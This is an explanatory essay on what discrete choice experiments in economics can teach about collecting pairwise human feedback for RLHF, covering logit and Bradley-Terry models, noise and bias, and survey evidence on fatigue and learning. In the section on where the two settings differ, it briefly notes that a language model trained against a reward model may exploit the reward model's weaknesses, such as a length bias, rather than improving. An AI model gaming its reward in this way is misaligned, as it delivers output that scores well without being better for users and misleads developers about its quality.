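# Lessons from discrete choice experiments for collecting human feedback on AI outputs

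## Choice experiments and human feedback: the model they share

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in a few described features. Economists use it to value things that people rarely buy separately, such as a shorter wait at a clinic or a greater distance from a power station. The method grew out of transport and market research in the early 1980s, according to the OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, and health researchers in particular have taken it up. Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, found 1,279 health papers on such experiments from 2018 to 2023. These surveys measure stated preferences, which researchers infer from answers to questions rather than from real purchases or actions.

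AI developers also collect choices. They show people two responses from a language model to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use those choices to fit a reward model, which can score any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge AI outputs, often for pay, are called annotators rather than respondents, the term for people who answer surveys.

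Economists have measured how the number, order and difficulty of their questions change people's answers. AI developers ask similar questions and analyse the answers with nearly the same equation, so they might be able to use those measurements. How far the measurements apply to AI feedback depends on what else the two practices have in common.

### Two tasks

Kazungu, Barasa and colleagues (2025), in *Examining national health insurance fund members’ preferences and trade-offs*, asked 402 members of Kenya's public health insurance scheme to choose between pairs of outpatient facilities. The question was a realistic one, because members had to pick a facility before they could get care. Each facility had six attributes, the survey term for described features: distance from home, waiting time, drug supply, cleanliness, the attitude of the staff, and whether a nurse, a clinical officer or a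 doctor would see the patient. Every attribute took one of two or three levels. A simplified choice task, with three of the attributes at levels from the study, looks like this:

| | Facility A | Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from home | 1 km | 5 km |
| Waiting time | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Prescribed drugs | Not always available | Always available |

Each member answered 12 tasks. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much of one attribute members would give up for another. On average, members would travel 17.8 km for a facility that always had drugs. The longest distance in the survey was 5 km, so that figure is a linear extrapolation well beyond the data. It is safer to conclude that a reliable drug supply matters far more to members than a few kilometres of travel.

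*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the AI case with a pair of responses from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response, which gave the right name but was also longer, more polite and more cautious. A single choice cannot show which of these differences mattered.

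### From utility to a probability

Economists usually start from random utility. They suppose that each option has some total value, or utility, to the person choosing, and split it in two:

U_A = V_A + e_A

V is the measured part. For a Kenyan facility, it is a weighted sum of the attributes, which adds an amount for drugs and subtracts an amount for each kilometre and each hour. The error e covers everything else, including features the analyst left out, a passing mood, and a line the respondent misread. The respondent picks A if U_A is larger than U_B, or equivalently, if V_A − V_B is larger than e_B − e_A.

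The analyst cannot see the errors, so the best available prediction is a probability, and that requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. The usual one is that they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. Its attraction is mostly convenience. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which gives a simple formula:

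P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(V_A − V_B)))

Economists call this the binary logit. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) credits 1974 work by the economist Daniel McFadden with formalising random utility and introducing the version of the logit for any number of options.

The scale, s, measures how strongly choices follow the difference in value, and it is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit. At s = 1, people choose A with probability 0.73. At s = 0.5, where the errors are twice as large, the probability drops to 0.62. As s approaches zero, the probability approaches 0.5 and choices become random.

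With the average weights that Kazungu and colleagues report (1.572 for reliable drugs, −0.082 per kilometre, −0.195 per hour), Facility B in the Kenyan example scores about 1.54 units higher than Facility A. A respondent with those weights would pick B roughly 82% of the time.

Replacing V with r, the score from a reward model, and setting s to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which most reward modelling still uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the RLHF formula is a binary logit, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the formula from Gumbel errors, as economists do. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, uses the same kind of reward difference.

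Both fields also fit their models the same way, by finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses. An economist would recognise this method but find the features strange. The Kenyan survey had six attributes that anyone can understand, while a language model such as LLaMA 7B represents a response as 4,096 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning. In practice, engineers also adjust the language model that produces those numbers, so the features change during training.

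The formula has two limits in both fields. First, only differences in value affect the choices, so adding ten points to every score does not change the choices. Second, s and V appear only as a product. If 62 people in 100 choose A, the analyst cannot tell whether A is better by 1 unit and people answered noisily, or better by half a unit and people answered carefully. The OECD notes that analysts typically assume that the scale, s, is one.

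This can mislead. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, show how researchers misread their models when they forget that every estimated weight has the scale mixed into it. Two groups with identical tastes will produce different weights if one of them answers less consistently, and an unwary analyst will report that the second group cares less about everything. Economists have a partial escape, which is to report ratios. Dividing the Kenyan weight for drugs by the weight for a kilometre gives about 19 km, and the scale cancels because it multiplies both. (The published 17.8 km comes from a model that estimates the trade-off directly.)

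The logistic curve is optional. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* keeps the idea that choices depend on a difference in reward but lets the data determine the shape of the curve. The two fields therefore share a more general model, in which people compare two values with some error and an analyst infers those values from their choices.

### Noise and bias

Question design can damage answers in two ways. It can make people less consistent, which lowers the scale. I can also push their choices in a particular direction, which needs an extra term in the formula:

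P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(V_A − V_B) + b)))

Here b is a bias towards A that is unrelated to A's value, such as a tendency to pick the option on the left.

Noisier answers mean that more of them are needed to show which option is better. In the earlier case, where A is better by 1 unit, about 14 independent answers are enough for the 95% margin of error around A's share to exclude one half when s = 1. When s = 0.5, it takes about 60. Halving the scale roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, but a large enough sample still shows that A is better.

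With bias, collecting more answers makes things worse. Suppose B is better than A by 0.3 units, s is still 1, and a bias adds 0.5 units towards A. People now choose A 55% of the time. After 100 answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and a careful analyst would say the result is unclear. After 10,000 answers, the margin is one point, and the same analyst would confidently conclude that A is better. The only remedies are to remove the bias, balance it out by design (for example, by showing each option on the left half the time), or measure it and subtract it.

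Noise doesn't affect the ranking only if it is spread evenly. Suppose annotators judge short responses at s = 1 and long ones at s = 0.5, because long ones are tiring to read. A reward model with a fixed scale of 1 will count an improvement in a long response as half as large as an equal improvement in a short one, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. Economists have reason to expect uneven noise. Davis and colleagues, in a working-paper version of their study, cite earlier research in which the error variance is thought to change with the complexity of the task, the number of options and the differences between attributes. It may also change during a session.

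Disagreement between people can also look like inconsistency within each person. If 73% of annotators always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, the pooled choices look exactly like those of identical people who each choose A 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover one neutral human preference; the resulting score depends on who was sampled and how the fitting weighs their answers. Choice modellers often allow for differences between people. Kazungu and colleagues, for instance, let the weights vary between respondents and also looked for groups with distinct tastes. A standard reward model has one score for everybody, so a low scale in pooled feedback may reflect careless annotators, honest disagreement, or both.

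### Where the two settings differ

A survey finding may not hold for annotators, even though the same equation describes both kinds of choice. Five differences affect whether it does, some making it more likely to hold and others less likely.

Survey designers decide exactly how the options in a choice experiment differ. *Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's purpose as inferring the relative impact of each attribute, which only works if the attributes vary independently. Seven attributes with two levels each make 128 possible options, so designers pick a subset that still separates the effects. An Italian survey on nuclear power, which the OECD uses as its example, had 576 possible scenarios. Its designers cut them to 64 pairs and gave each respondent eight.

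Nobody designs the differences between two chatbot responses in this way. Accuracy, length, tone and caution all change at once, as they did in the South African example. Reynolds and colleagues discuss the same problem for photographs of faces, where people with tattoos may also dress differently. Their remedy is to code the extra features and adjust for them statistically, which helps only if the features are not perfectly correlated. Some feedback questions come closer to a designed comparison. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, 2025) gives an example in which two responses about the weather both report 28 degrees and humidity, one flatly and the other in a chatty voice, but the chatty response is also longer. Survey results about a particular attribute, or about the number of attributes, therefore have no exact counterpart in ordinary feedback data.

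The amount of work each person does also differs. Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, reviewed 301 health studies from 2013 to 2017. The median study gave each person 12 tasks, and more than four in five gave 16 or fewer. In the vaccine surveys reviewed in *Vaccine preferences driving vaccine-decision making of different target groups*, the number of tasks ranged from 4 to 36. Annotators do this as a job, and a single annotator can plausibly make hundreds of comparisons or more, though firm counts are scarce. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the collection of such data the most opaque part of modern post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. A survey that follows people through 16 tasks provides little evidence about how they would answer the 400th.

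Long runs of answers from a few people also carry less information than the number of answers suggests, because one person's errors tend to be similar. Analysts often treat each answer as independent, which the OECD warns overstates the information in the data. A crude correction multiplies the standard errors by the square root of the number of questions per person, which is 3.5 for 12 questions and 20 for 400.

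The two methods also differ in who answers. The Kenyan respondents took part once, in groups of 10 to 15 that local health volunteers had gathered, and data collectors guided them through the form. Annotators go through a selection process first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose values RLHF reflects (not the survey by Liu and colleagues with the same main title), describes how OpenAI tested candidates on spotting potentially offensive content, on the consistency of their comparisons, and on writing responses to sensitive prompts. People who passed such a test and do the work daily should need less practice than newcomers, but they may also have found shortcuts, particularly if their pay depends on speed. Feedback also comes from ordinary ChatGPT users, who, as Lambert shows, are asked to choose between two responses and are in some ways closer to survey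 respondents.

Survey respondents and annotators also have different aims, and this may be the deepest difference between them. A survey respondent reports a personal preference and cannot be wrong about it (though researchers doubt whether every answer reflects a preference at all). Annotators often work from written rules. Lambert describes pages of guidance on how annotators for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, should rank responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for; they may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks; or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In the first role, an annotator's answer can be wrong, and the designers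 can check it against their own judgement, a check that is not possible in a survey of personal preferences.

Where a correct answer exists, researchers studying question design can measure errors directly, while survey economists have to infer them from inconsistency. Some survey findings, however, concern people working out what they want, which is different from what an annotator learns by applying a rulebook. Because a tired person misreads a rulebook as easily as a price list, findings about attention and effort seem more likely to transfer than findings about how people form tastes.

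Finally, the two fields use their results differently. A survey usually produces a handful of average trade-offs, which the analyst can report as ratios that don't depend on the scale. A reward model has to score responses that no annotator ever saw, and the language model is then trained against those scores. Liu and colleagues write the training objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Under that objective, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Noise that shrinks the rewards therefore keeps the trained model closer to the original, which a developer can offset by lowering the penalty. Bias is more dangerous because training favours whatever scores well, and Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. A slight bias towards long responses would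 distort one weight in a survey, but in RLHF it can lead the finished model to write long responses routinely.

### Feedback collection as survey design

Some researchers argue that the resemblance goes beyond the mathematics. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter have urged AI researchers to learn from survey methodology because, they say, few of them have any training in collecting data. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is itself a form of survey research, since it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements. They say it is also a form of content moderation, because those judgements decide what a model may and may not produce. They focus on how companies select annotators and instruct them on what to value. In their view, current practice falls short of survey research standards in construct validity (whether the question measures what it is supposed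 to measure), the definition of the population, aggregation and interpretation. In an earlier essay for CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), Booth wrote more bluntly that companies choose people with agreeable preferences and proceed by "telling them what their preferences should mean".

The argument is persuasive up to a point. If developers treat the choices as a measurement of what people want, the rules for such measurements apply. But D'Alonzo and colleagues base their case on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which cannot show how much a long session or a crowded screen changes an annotator's answers. The other half of their thesis, that annotators are enforcing a policy, also limits the first. To the extent that it is true, annotators are doing what moderators do, and studies of moderators and other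 labellers may be a better guide than studies of patients choosing clinics.

Evidence for a claim about the design of feedback questions comes in three grades. The best is an effect that researchers have measured in pairwise feedback on AI outputs, where people compare two responses. The second is an effect measured in other labelling work, such as tagging images or judging whether a comment is offensive. The workers and the pay may be much the same, but the task is usually shorter and often has no second option to compare. The weakest grade, for this purpose, is an effect known only from surveys, because applying it to annotators is still an inference, even if dozens of careful experiments support it. Such an effect is a good reason to run a test, and reason enough to take a precaution that takes almost no time or money.

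## Fatigue and learning in stated-preference surveys

Someone who answers a dozen choice tasks in a row may get worse at them through tiredness or boredom, or better as the questions become familiar. Economists call the decline fatigue and the improvement learning. The balance between them affects both the accuracy and the cost of a survey. Asking the same person another question costs almost nothing compared with recruiting someone new, so survey designers would like to ask each person as many questions as they can bear.

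### Measuring a change during a survey

Nobody can observe a respondent's care directly, so analysts look for its effect on the scale, which measures how strongly choices follow differences in value. They give every position in the sequence its own scale:

U = a_t V + e

Here t is the task number, and V and e are the measured value and the error, as before. The analyst sets a_1 to 1, because choices reveal only relative scales. If a_8 were 0.5, the scale in the eighth task would be half that in the first. A falling a_t suggests fatigue and a rising one suggests learning. But a_t reflects only the net effect, and a respondent may come to understand the questions better while caring about them less, so the two changes can cancel out.

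To separate fatigue from task difficulty, the survey has to randomize the order of the tasks for each respondent. If everybody answered the same 12 tasks in the same order and the last one was the hardest, a_12 would be low even if nobody had tired, because harder tasks tend to lower the scale. With a random order, each task comes early for some people and late for others, so its difficulty is not correlated with its position. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, say it is unclear whether most earlier studies of fatigue randomized the order.

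Analysts also have to distinguish noisier answers from changed preferences. In the Kenyan clinic survey, the weights implied that a member would travel about 19 km for a reliable drug supply. If the weights for drugs and distance both halved by the last task, that figure would stay the same, and members would just be answering less consistently. If only the weight for drugs halved, the figure would drop to just under 10 km, and the late answers would reflect different priorities. A model in which only a_t can change would treat that change in priorities as a change in noise.

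Hess and colleagues therefore also estimate a full set of weights for each task, divide them by that task's a_t, and look for trends in the rescaled weights. Even then, a trend can be hard to interpret, because a respondent who comes to rely on one attribute may have worked out what matters or may have stopped reading the others.

### The Dutch railway study

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from Bradley and Daly (1994), *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. They analysed a survey for Dutch Railways in which 243 people compared train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. Each person had their own set of nine services, which a computer showed two at a time, in random order, until it could infer a complete ranking. This took between 10 and 16 comparisons. The first pair was a warm-up in which one service was plainly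 better, so Bradley and Daly measured the scale relative to the comparisons straight after it.

| Position of the comparison | Scale |
|---|---|
| 2nd and 3rd | 1.00 |
| 4th and 5th | 0.76 |
| 6th and 7th | 0.71 |
| 8th and 9th | 0.66 |
| 10th and 11th | 0.57 |
| 12th and 13th | 0.33 |
| 14th and later | 0.36 |

Bradley and Daly checked whether their method had created the decline by simulating answers to the same pairs with equal noise throughout. The decline did not appear in the simulated data, so they concluded that fatigue was real and advised against asking for more than about ten comparisons in one experiment.

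Fatigue had very little effect on the survey's results. The estimated value of an hour of passengers' travel time was 11.60 guilders when the model left out fatigue and 11.24 guilders when it included the scales in the table. Bradley and Daly suggested that the random order of the pairs had protected the estimates.

Tiredness may not explain the whole decline. Hess and colleagues point out that the same nine services kept coming back. With about 13 comparisons per person, each service appeared roughly three times, which could have bored respondents. The way the computer chose pairs may also have contributed. It skipped comparisons whose result it could infer from earlier answers, so the pairs left for the end were probably more often ones the respondent found close. A model with the same weights for everyone would predict some of those choices too confidently, making the answers look noisy.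 The simulation could not rule this out, because the real answers had already determined which pairs it included.

### Later surveys

The railway study still became a standard reference. Hess and colleagues mention that a 2010 review of passenger forecasts for California's high-speed railway even suggested that model results are unreliable if they ignore how error grows during a survey. By then, other surveys had produced mixed results.

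Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied five features of a survey, including the number of tasks. All five affected the consistency of choices, but none had a systematic effect on willingness to pay. Hess and colleagues report that respondents in that study became more consistent over the first nine tasks and less consistent afterwards. They cite another survey in which the turning point came after six tasks, and one with 16 tasks in which learning dominated for the first ten. In another 16-task survey, the most reliable answers came in the last task. Two surveys with eight and nine tasks showed neither learning nor fatigue, while one with 12 tasks had noisier answers in its second half. The survey format may also matter, since in a study that compared online and postal questionnaires, only the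 online respondents got worse as they went along.

Very few experiments have gone much beyond 20 tasks. The main exception is work by the marketing researchers Brazell and Louviere, who used up to 96. Rolfe, Bennett and Louviere report in *What information do the error terms hide in Choice Modelling environmental valuation* that consistency in that work seemed to improve over the first 36 tasks and decline after about 50. The differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence for a turning point is only suggestive. Still, the results make it hard to believe that people generally wear out after ten questions.

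Researchers can also give different groups surveys of different lengths and compare the results. *Does the number of choice sets matter?* (Bech, Kjaer and Lauridsen, 2011) did this in a web survey with between five and 17 tasks per person. According to Hess and colleagues, people with 17 tasks answered slightly more noisily than people with five, but people with nine answered more consistently than people with five. *How much is too much?* (2007), a Swedish study of what households would pay to avoid power cuts, also compared survey lengths and found no significant effect on willingness to pay. These comparisons understate late fatigue because the average for a long survey includes its early answers.

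### Nine samples with random order

In 2012, Andrew Daly, co-author of the railway study, re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher, using data from five transport surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States. They split the surveys into nine samples with about 7,200 people in total. Respondents chose between two or three options with two to six attributes, and all of them saw their tasks in random order. The table gives the scale in the final task relative to the first. The second-to-last column comes from a simple model, in which everybody has the same weights, and the last column comes from a more flexible model, in which some weights vary between people.

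| Sample | People | Tasks each | Final scale, same weights | Final scale, varying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| British rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
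| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Commuters in a second Australian city | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

Many of these figures are imprecise, and most are statistically indistinguishable from 1, but they show no general decline. In the simple model, only the Danish non-commuters ended with a significantly lower scale than they started with. Their scale fell between the first and second tasks, which Hess and colleagues attribute to a strong tendency to pick the left-hand option in the first task. In the flexible model, no sample ended significantly lower, and all three Australian samples ended significantly higher.

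Hess and colleagues ran six tests on each sample. For three of them, they fitted one model to the whole survey and checked whether separate scales for each task improved the fit, whether those scales followed a trend, and whether allowing for them changed the estimated trade-offs. In the simple model, separate scales improved the fit significantly in six of the nine samples, so consistency varied from task to task, but not in the pattern expected from fatigue. The trade-offs hardly changed, and none of the changes was statistically significant in any sample. For example, drivers in the first Atlanta sample valued an hour at $11.45 with a single scale and $11.44 with separate ones.

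For the other three tests, they fitted a separate simple model to each task. They checked whether this improved the fit further, whether the fit improved or worsened during the survey, and whether particular weights changed once they had removed differences in scale. Separate models fitted significantly better in eight of the nine samples, so something besides noise was changing. The fit improved significantly as the survey went on in four samples and worsened significantly in none. Most changes in weights looked random. Among the few exceptions, British rail passengers became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, by different amounts.

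Correcting for scale does not change the trade-offs, but they can still depend on how many tasks the analyst includes. In the second Australian city, the value that commuters put on avoiding slow traffic changed considerably as Hess and colleagues added later tasks to the analysis. Across the samples, such values rose more often than they fell. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may begin by avoiding high costs and only later learn to weigh what they would get for the money.

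The 2012 results are much stronger evidence than a single survey, and they justify asking more than ten questions, but they don't rule out that some respondents tired. In the second Australian city, the scale in the simple model rose to 1.65 by the twelfth task and fell to 1.31 by the sixteenth. This could reflect learning followed by fatigue, but the standard errors are roughly 0.19 and 0.16, so it could easily be chance. No one answered more than 16 tasks, so the results don't cover sessions several times as long.

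### Differences between respondents

In the British rail sample, scale rose to 1.61 by the end in a model that gave everyone the same weights, but fell to 0.87 in one that let weights vary between people. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, but an analyst who overlooked this could have reported learning from the first model and fatigue from the second.

*Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014) argues that this problem explains a significant part of the disagreement between earlier studies. It shows that the apparent size of learning and fatigue effects can change when the model allows people to differ in preferences and scale.

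For example, suppose that in the first task, everyone is unsure and has a 70% chance of choosing a cheap, slow train over a fast, expensive one. By the tenth task, half of them have decided that they always want the cheap train and the other half the fast one. Each person is now perfectly consistent, but the pooled choices have gone from 70–30 to 50–50. In a model with one set of weights for everyone, people would appear to have started choosing at random.

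People may also differ in whether they tire. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, studied a survey about protecting rare fish in the Lough Melvin catchment in Ireland. They divided the tasks into early, middle and late phases and used a model to estimate what share of respondents kept the same preferences and scale throughout, and what share changed in the early phase, the late phase or both.

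About two-thirds of respondents were stable in both respects. The rest changed either their preferences or their consistency, in roughly equal numbers. The most common pattern among them was learning at the start and fatigue at the end. Allowing for these groups also changed the estimates of willingness to pay, in contrast to the results of Hess and colleagues. The shares are estimates for the whole sample, and the model can give only a probability that any one person belongs to a group.

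An average can make severe fatigue in a minority of respondents look mild. Suppose that a third of respondents drop to half their original scale while everyone else stays the same. For a difference in value of 1 unit, the share choosing the better option falls from 73% to 69%, which an analyst would read as a drop in scale from 1 to about 0.82. A mild decline among all respondents would look the same, but the right response would differ, because shortening the survey for everyone would lose good answers from the stable majority.

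Two recent health surveys found small changes in respondents' choices as the survey went on. In *Balancing the rota*, Dall’Ora, Barker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,449 British nurses to make 12 choices, each between two shift patterns. Including each task's position in the model improved its fit slightly but clearly. Nurses became more averse to losing all their whole weekends off in later tasks, while their views on night work and pay stayed comparatively stable. This suggests a shift in priorities more than a general decline in how carefully they answered, which would have weakened all the weights together.

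Dall'Ora and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the nurses developed sharper preferences, got tired, or began to answer strategically. They also do not report randomizing the task order, so the content of the later tasks may have played a part. Tiredness seems the least likely cause, since the median nurse finished in just over seven minutes.

In *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, Nguyen, Jokimäki and colleagues (2021) showed each of 1,005 adults in Finland eight descriptions of the life of someone who looks after a relative or friend. For each description, people picked the best and worst things about that life, then the second best and second worst. The scale in the last four tasks was 1.069 relative to the first four, which suggests a little learning. The result is fragile, because the researchers found no significant difference when they compared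 the first one, two or three tasks with the rest. They had also excluded anyone who finished the tasks in under four and a half minutes, which probably removed some of the least careful people.

In the Finnish survey, scale differed much more between people than between early and late tasks. Respondents who spent more than six and a half minutes on the tasks had a scale 1.24 times that of faster respondents, and people with degrees had a similar advantage over those without. At least in a survey this short, who answers and how quickly may matter more than whether a task comes second or seventh.

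### Learning the task and discovering a preference

During a survey, respondents can learn how the exercise works: what the attributes mean, where to look, and how large or small the numbers can get. Economists call this institutional learning. Respondents can also find out what they want, which Campbell and colleagues call value learning. For example, someone who has never thought about rare fish may understand the question perfectly and still have no settled answer.

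Rolfe and colleagues, who studied how people value tropical rainforest, draw a related statistical distinction between respondents who apply the same criteria more reliably, which raises the scale, and those who change their criteria, which changes the weights and therefore the trade-offs. A rising scale and changing weights are imperfect signs of institutional learning and value learning, respectively. Someone who finally understands what "travel time variability" means will start to give it weight without having changed any preference, and someone who has just discovered a preference may also become more consistent.

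In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, the best-known account of value learning. It holds that people develop stable, consistent preferences through practice and repetition, and that their first choices may not reflect those preferences. In later experiments with Kathryn Zeiler, Plott studied the common finding that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Campbell and colleagues report that this gap shrank after participants had made a series of valuations.

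Bateman and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2008 with contingent valuation, a type of survey that asks people whether they would pay a stated amount for something, such as an environmental improvement. This method has two well-known problems. People's valuations shift towards the amount in the question, an effect called anchoring, and a single yes-or-no question can give a different valuation from one with a follow-up at a higher or lower amount. Both problems appeared when respondents valued their first good but, as Hess and colleagues describe the study, weakened and eventually disappeared as respondents valued more goods.

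This is better evidence of value learning than a rising scale would be, because a respondent who gives up and always picks the cheapest option will also be consistent, without having learned anything about their own values. Bateman and colleagues showed that an irrelevant number had lost its influence, which such a rule would not obviously explain. However, the respondents may partly have been learning how the questions work, and the questions differed from those in a choice experiment.

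Whether respondents are learning or tiring affects which answers to trust. If they are discovering their preferences, their later answers are better, and an analyst who drops those to avoid fatigue may be discarding the best data. Early answers are better if respondents are only tiring. For people who do both, like many of the unstable respondents in the Irish survey, the best answers may come in the middle.

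### What a noisier answer is worth

Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity, puts a price on lost consistency. If the unknown quantity is the difference in value between two options, and the analyst knows the scale s, one answer carries

I = s² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of choosing the better option. With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(nI).

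Take a difference of 1 unit. At a scale of 1, p is 0.731 and the information per answer is 0.197. If the scale halves, p falls to 0.622 and the information to 0.059, about 30% of what it was. The survey then needs about 3.3 times as many answers for the same precision. To get the standard error down to 0.1, for example, it would take around 510 answers at the higher scale and around 1,700 at the lower one. (The fourfold increase in the previous section was for a slightly different goal, showing that more than half of people prefer the better option.)

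In the Dutch railway study, the scale was 0.33 by the twelfth and thirteenth comparisons. By the same formula, for a difference of 1 unit, an answer at that point carried about a seventh as much information as one at the second or third. By contrast, the Finnish learning effect of 1.069 increased the information in each answer by about 11%.

If fatigue adds only noise, a tired respondent's answers are still informative, though less so than a fresh respondent's. When new respondents are easy to find, it makes sense to stop early and recruit another. When they are scarce, as they might be in a survey of people with a rare disease, a few more noisy answers may be worth having. This reasoning fails if tired respondents start to favour a particular option or ignore an attribute, because their extra answers would then add bias as well as information.

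### Remedies in survey design

The usual remedy for early confusion is to start with practice tasks and exclude them from the analysis. Rolfe and colleagues cite recommendations to include one or more practice tasks, or to show people an example and the full range of each attribute in advance. They also mention a 1977 study in which respondents settled on a way of deciding after three tasks with three attributes each, and infer that more complicated surveys need more than three practice tasks. That may be impractical if each person answers only 12 tasks. The evidence for this advice is also limited, and Rolfe and colleagues acknowledge that many of the field's working rules come from marketing practice and practitioners' intuition and experience. Practice should help people learn the format, but a couple of warm-up questions may be too few for them to discover what they think of an unfamiliar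 good.

To limit fatigue, designers split a long list of tasks into blocks and give each person one block. Nguyen and colleagues divided 32 descriptions into four blocks of eight and assigned them at random, so they collected answers about all 32 without asking anyone to judge more than eight. This approach requires a larger sample, because only a quarter of the respondents judge each description. Random assignment matters because if one block went mostly to older people, the analyst could confuse the effect of age with the effect of the tasks in that block.

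Randomising the task order limits the bias from the remaining fatigue. If a survey put all its large fare increases at the end, when people are paying less attention, fares would seem to matter less than they do. Giving each respondent a different random order spreads the inattention evenly across small and large increases, so the estimated trade-offs stay roughly right. The British rail survey had three sets of five tasks, which covered time against cost, time against safety, and safety against cost. Its designers randomised the tasks within each set and assigned equal numbers of people to each of the six possible orders of the sets, so that no trade-off always came last.

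## Fatigue and learning among people who judge AI outputs

Most of the surveys in the previous section stopped at 16 tasks or fewer. An annotator who spends 45 seconds on each pair of chatbot responses will finish 16 pairs in 12 minutes and may keep going for the rest of the day. Annotators therefore have far more time to get tired, but also to learn. Because they work for pay, they have a reason to continue after they lose concentration.

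### Pairwise comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from Du (2025). *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* compared three ways of recording a preference between two responses. Du randomly divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group picked the better response, another used a five-point scale, and the third set two sliders for each response, one for support and one for opposition. The interface counted whatever was left of 100% as hesitation.

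| | Binary choice | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality per hour | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Seconds per pair | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Difficulty, as annotators rated it (1–10) | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Consistency with own answers a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Du reports that quality fell in every group, which would mean that fatigue outweighed any learning. But Du never defines quality. If it is the share of good answers, from 0 to 1, someone in the binary group who started at 0.9 would fall to 0.5 after five hours, no better than chance. Either the rate applies only to a short stretch of work or quality is measured in a different unit. Du also gives no margin of error for the hourly loss, and in a group of five, one person who tires easily could account for most of the difference between formats. The study gives reason to suspect fatigue in pairwise feedback,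 but no usable estimate of how large the effect is.

The last row of the table matters for measuring fatigue because it shows how often people contradict themselves even without it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar figure. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response both times 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (74%) than slightly better (59%).

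The logit model explains these numbers by treating choices as probabilistic. Someone who picks a particular response with probability 0.8 will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. So if all the pairs were equally hard and nobody called a tie, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their usual favourite four times out of five. Finding that a third of late answers differ from early ones therefore does not by itself show fatigue. The late answers would have to be less consistent than this baseline, which is uncertain by at least ten percentage points either way with only 75 comparisons.

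No one has yet estimated a curve for pairwise feedback like the one from the Dutch railway study, with a separate scale parameter for each stage of the session. Doing so would require little more than showing pairs in random order and recording when each annotator made each comparison. The better evidence on the effect of time on task comes from other kinds of labelling.

### Tired annotators and moving standards

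Much labelling work concerns one item at a time: whether a comment is offensive, or whether an answer is correct. This requires a standard as well as attention, and the standard can move. For a yes-or-no label, the logit becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(V − c)))

where V is how offensive the comment seems and c is the annotator's cutoff. Fatigue that only adds noise lowers s, which pulls every probability towards one half. A moving standard changes c, which pushes all the probabilities up or all of them down. Learning can do either: annotators may apply the same cutoff more reliably, or they may move it closer to where the instructions put it.

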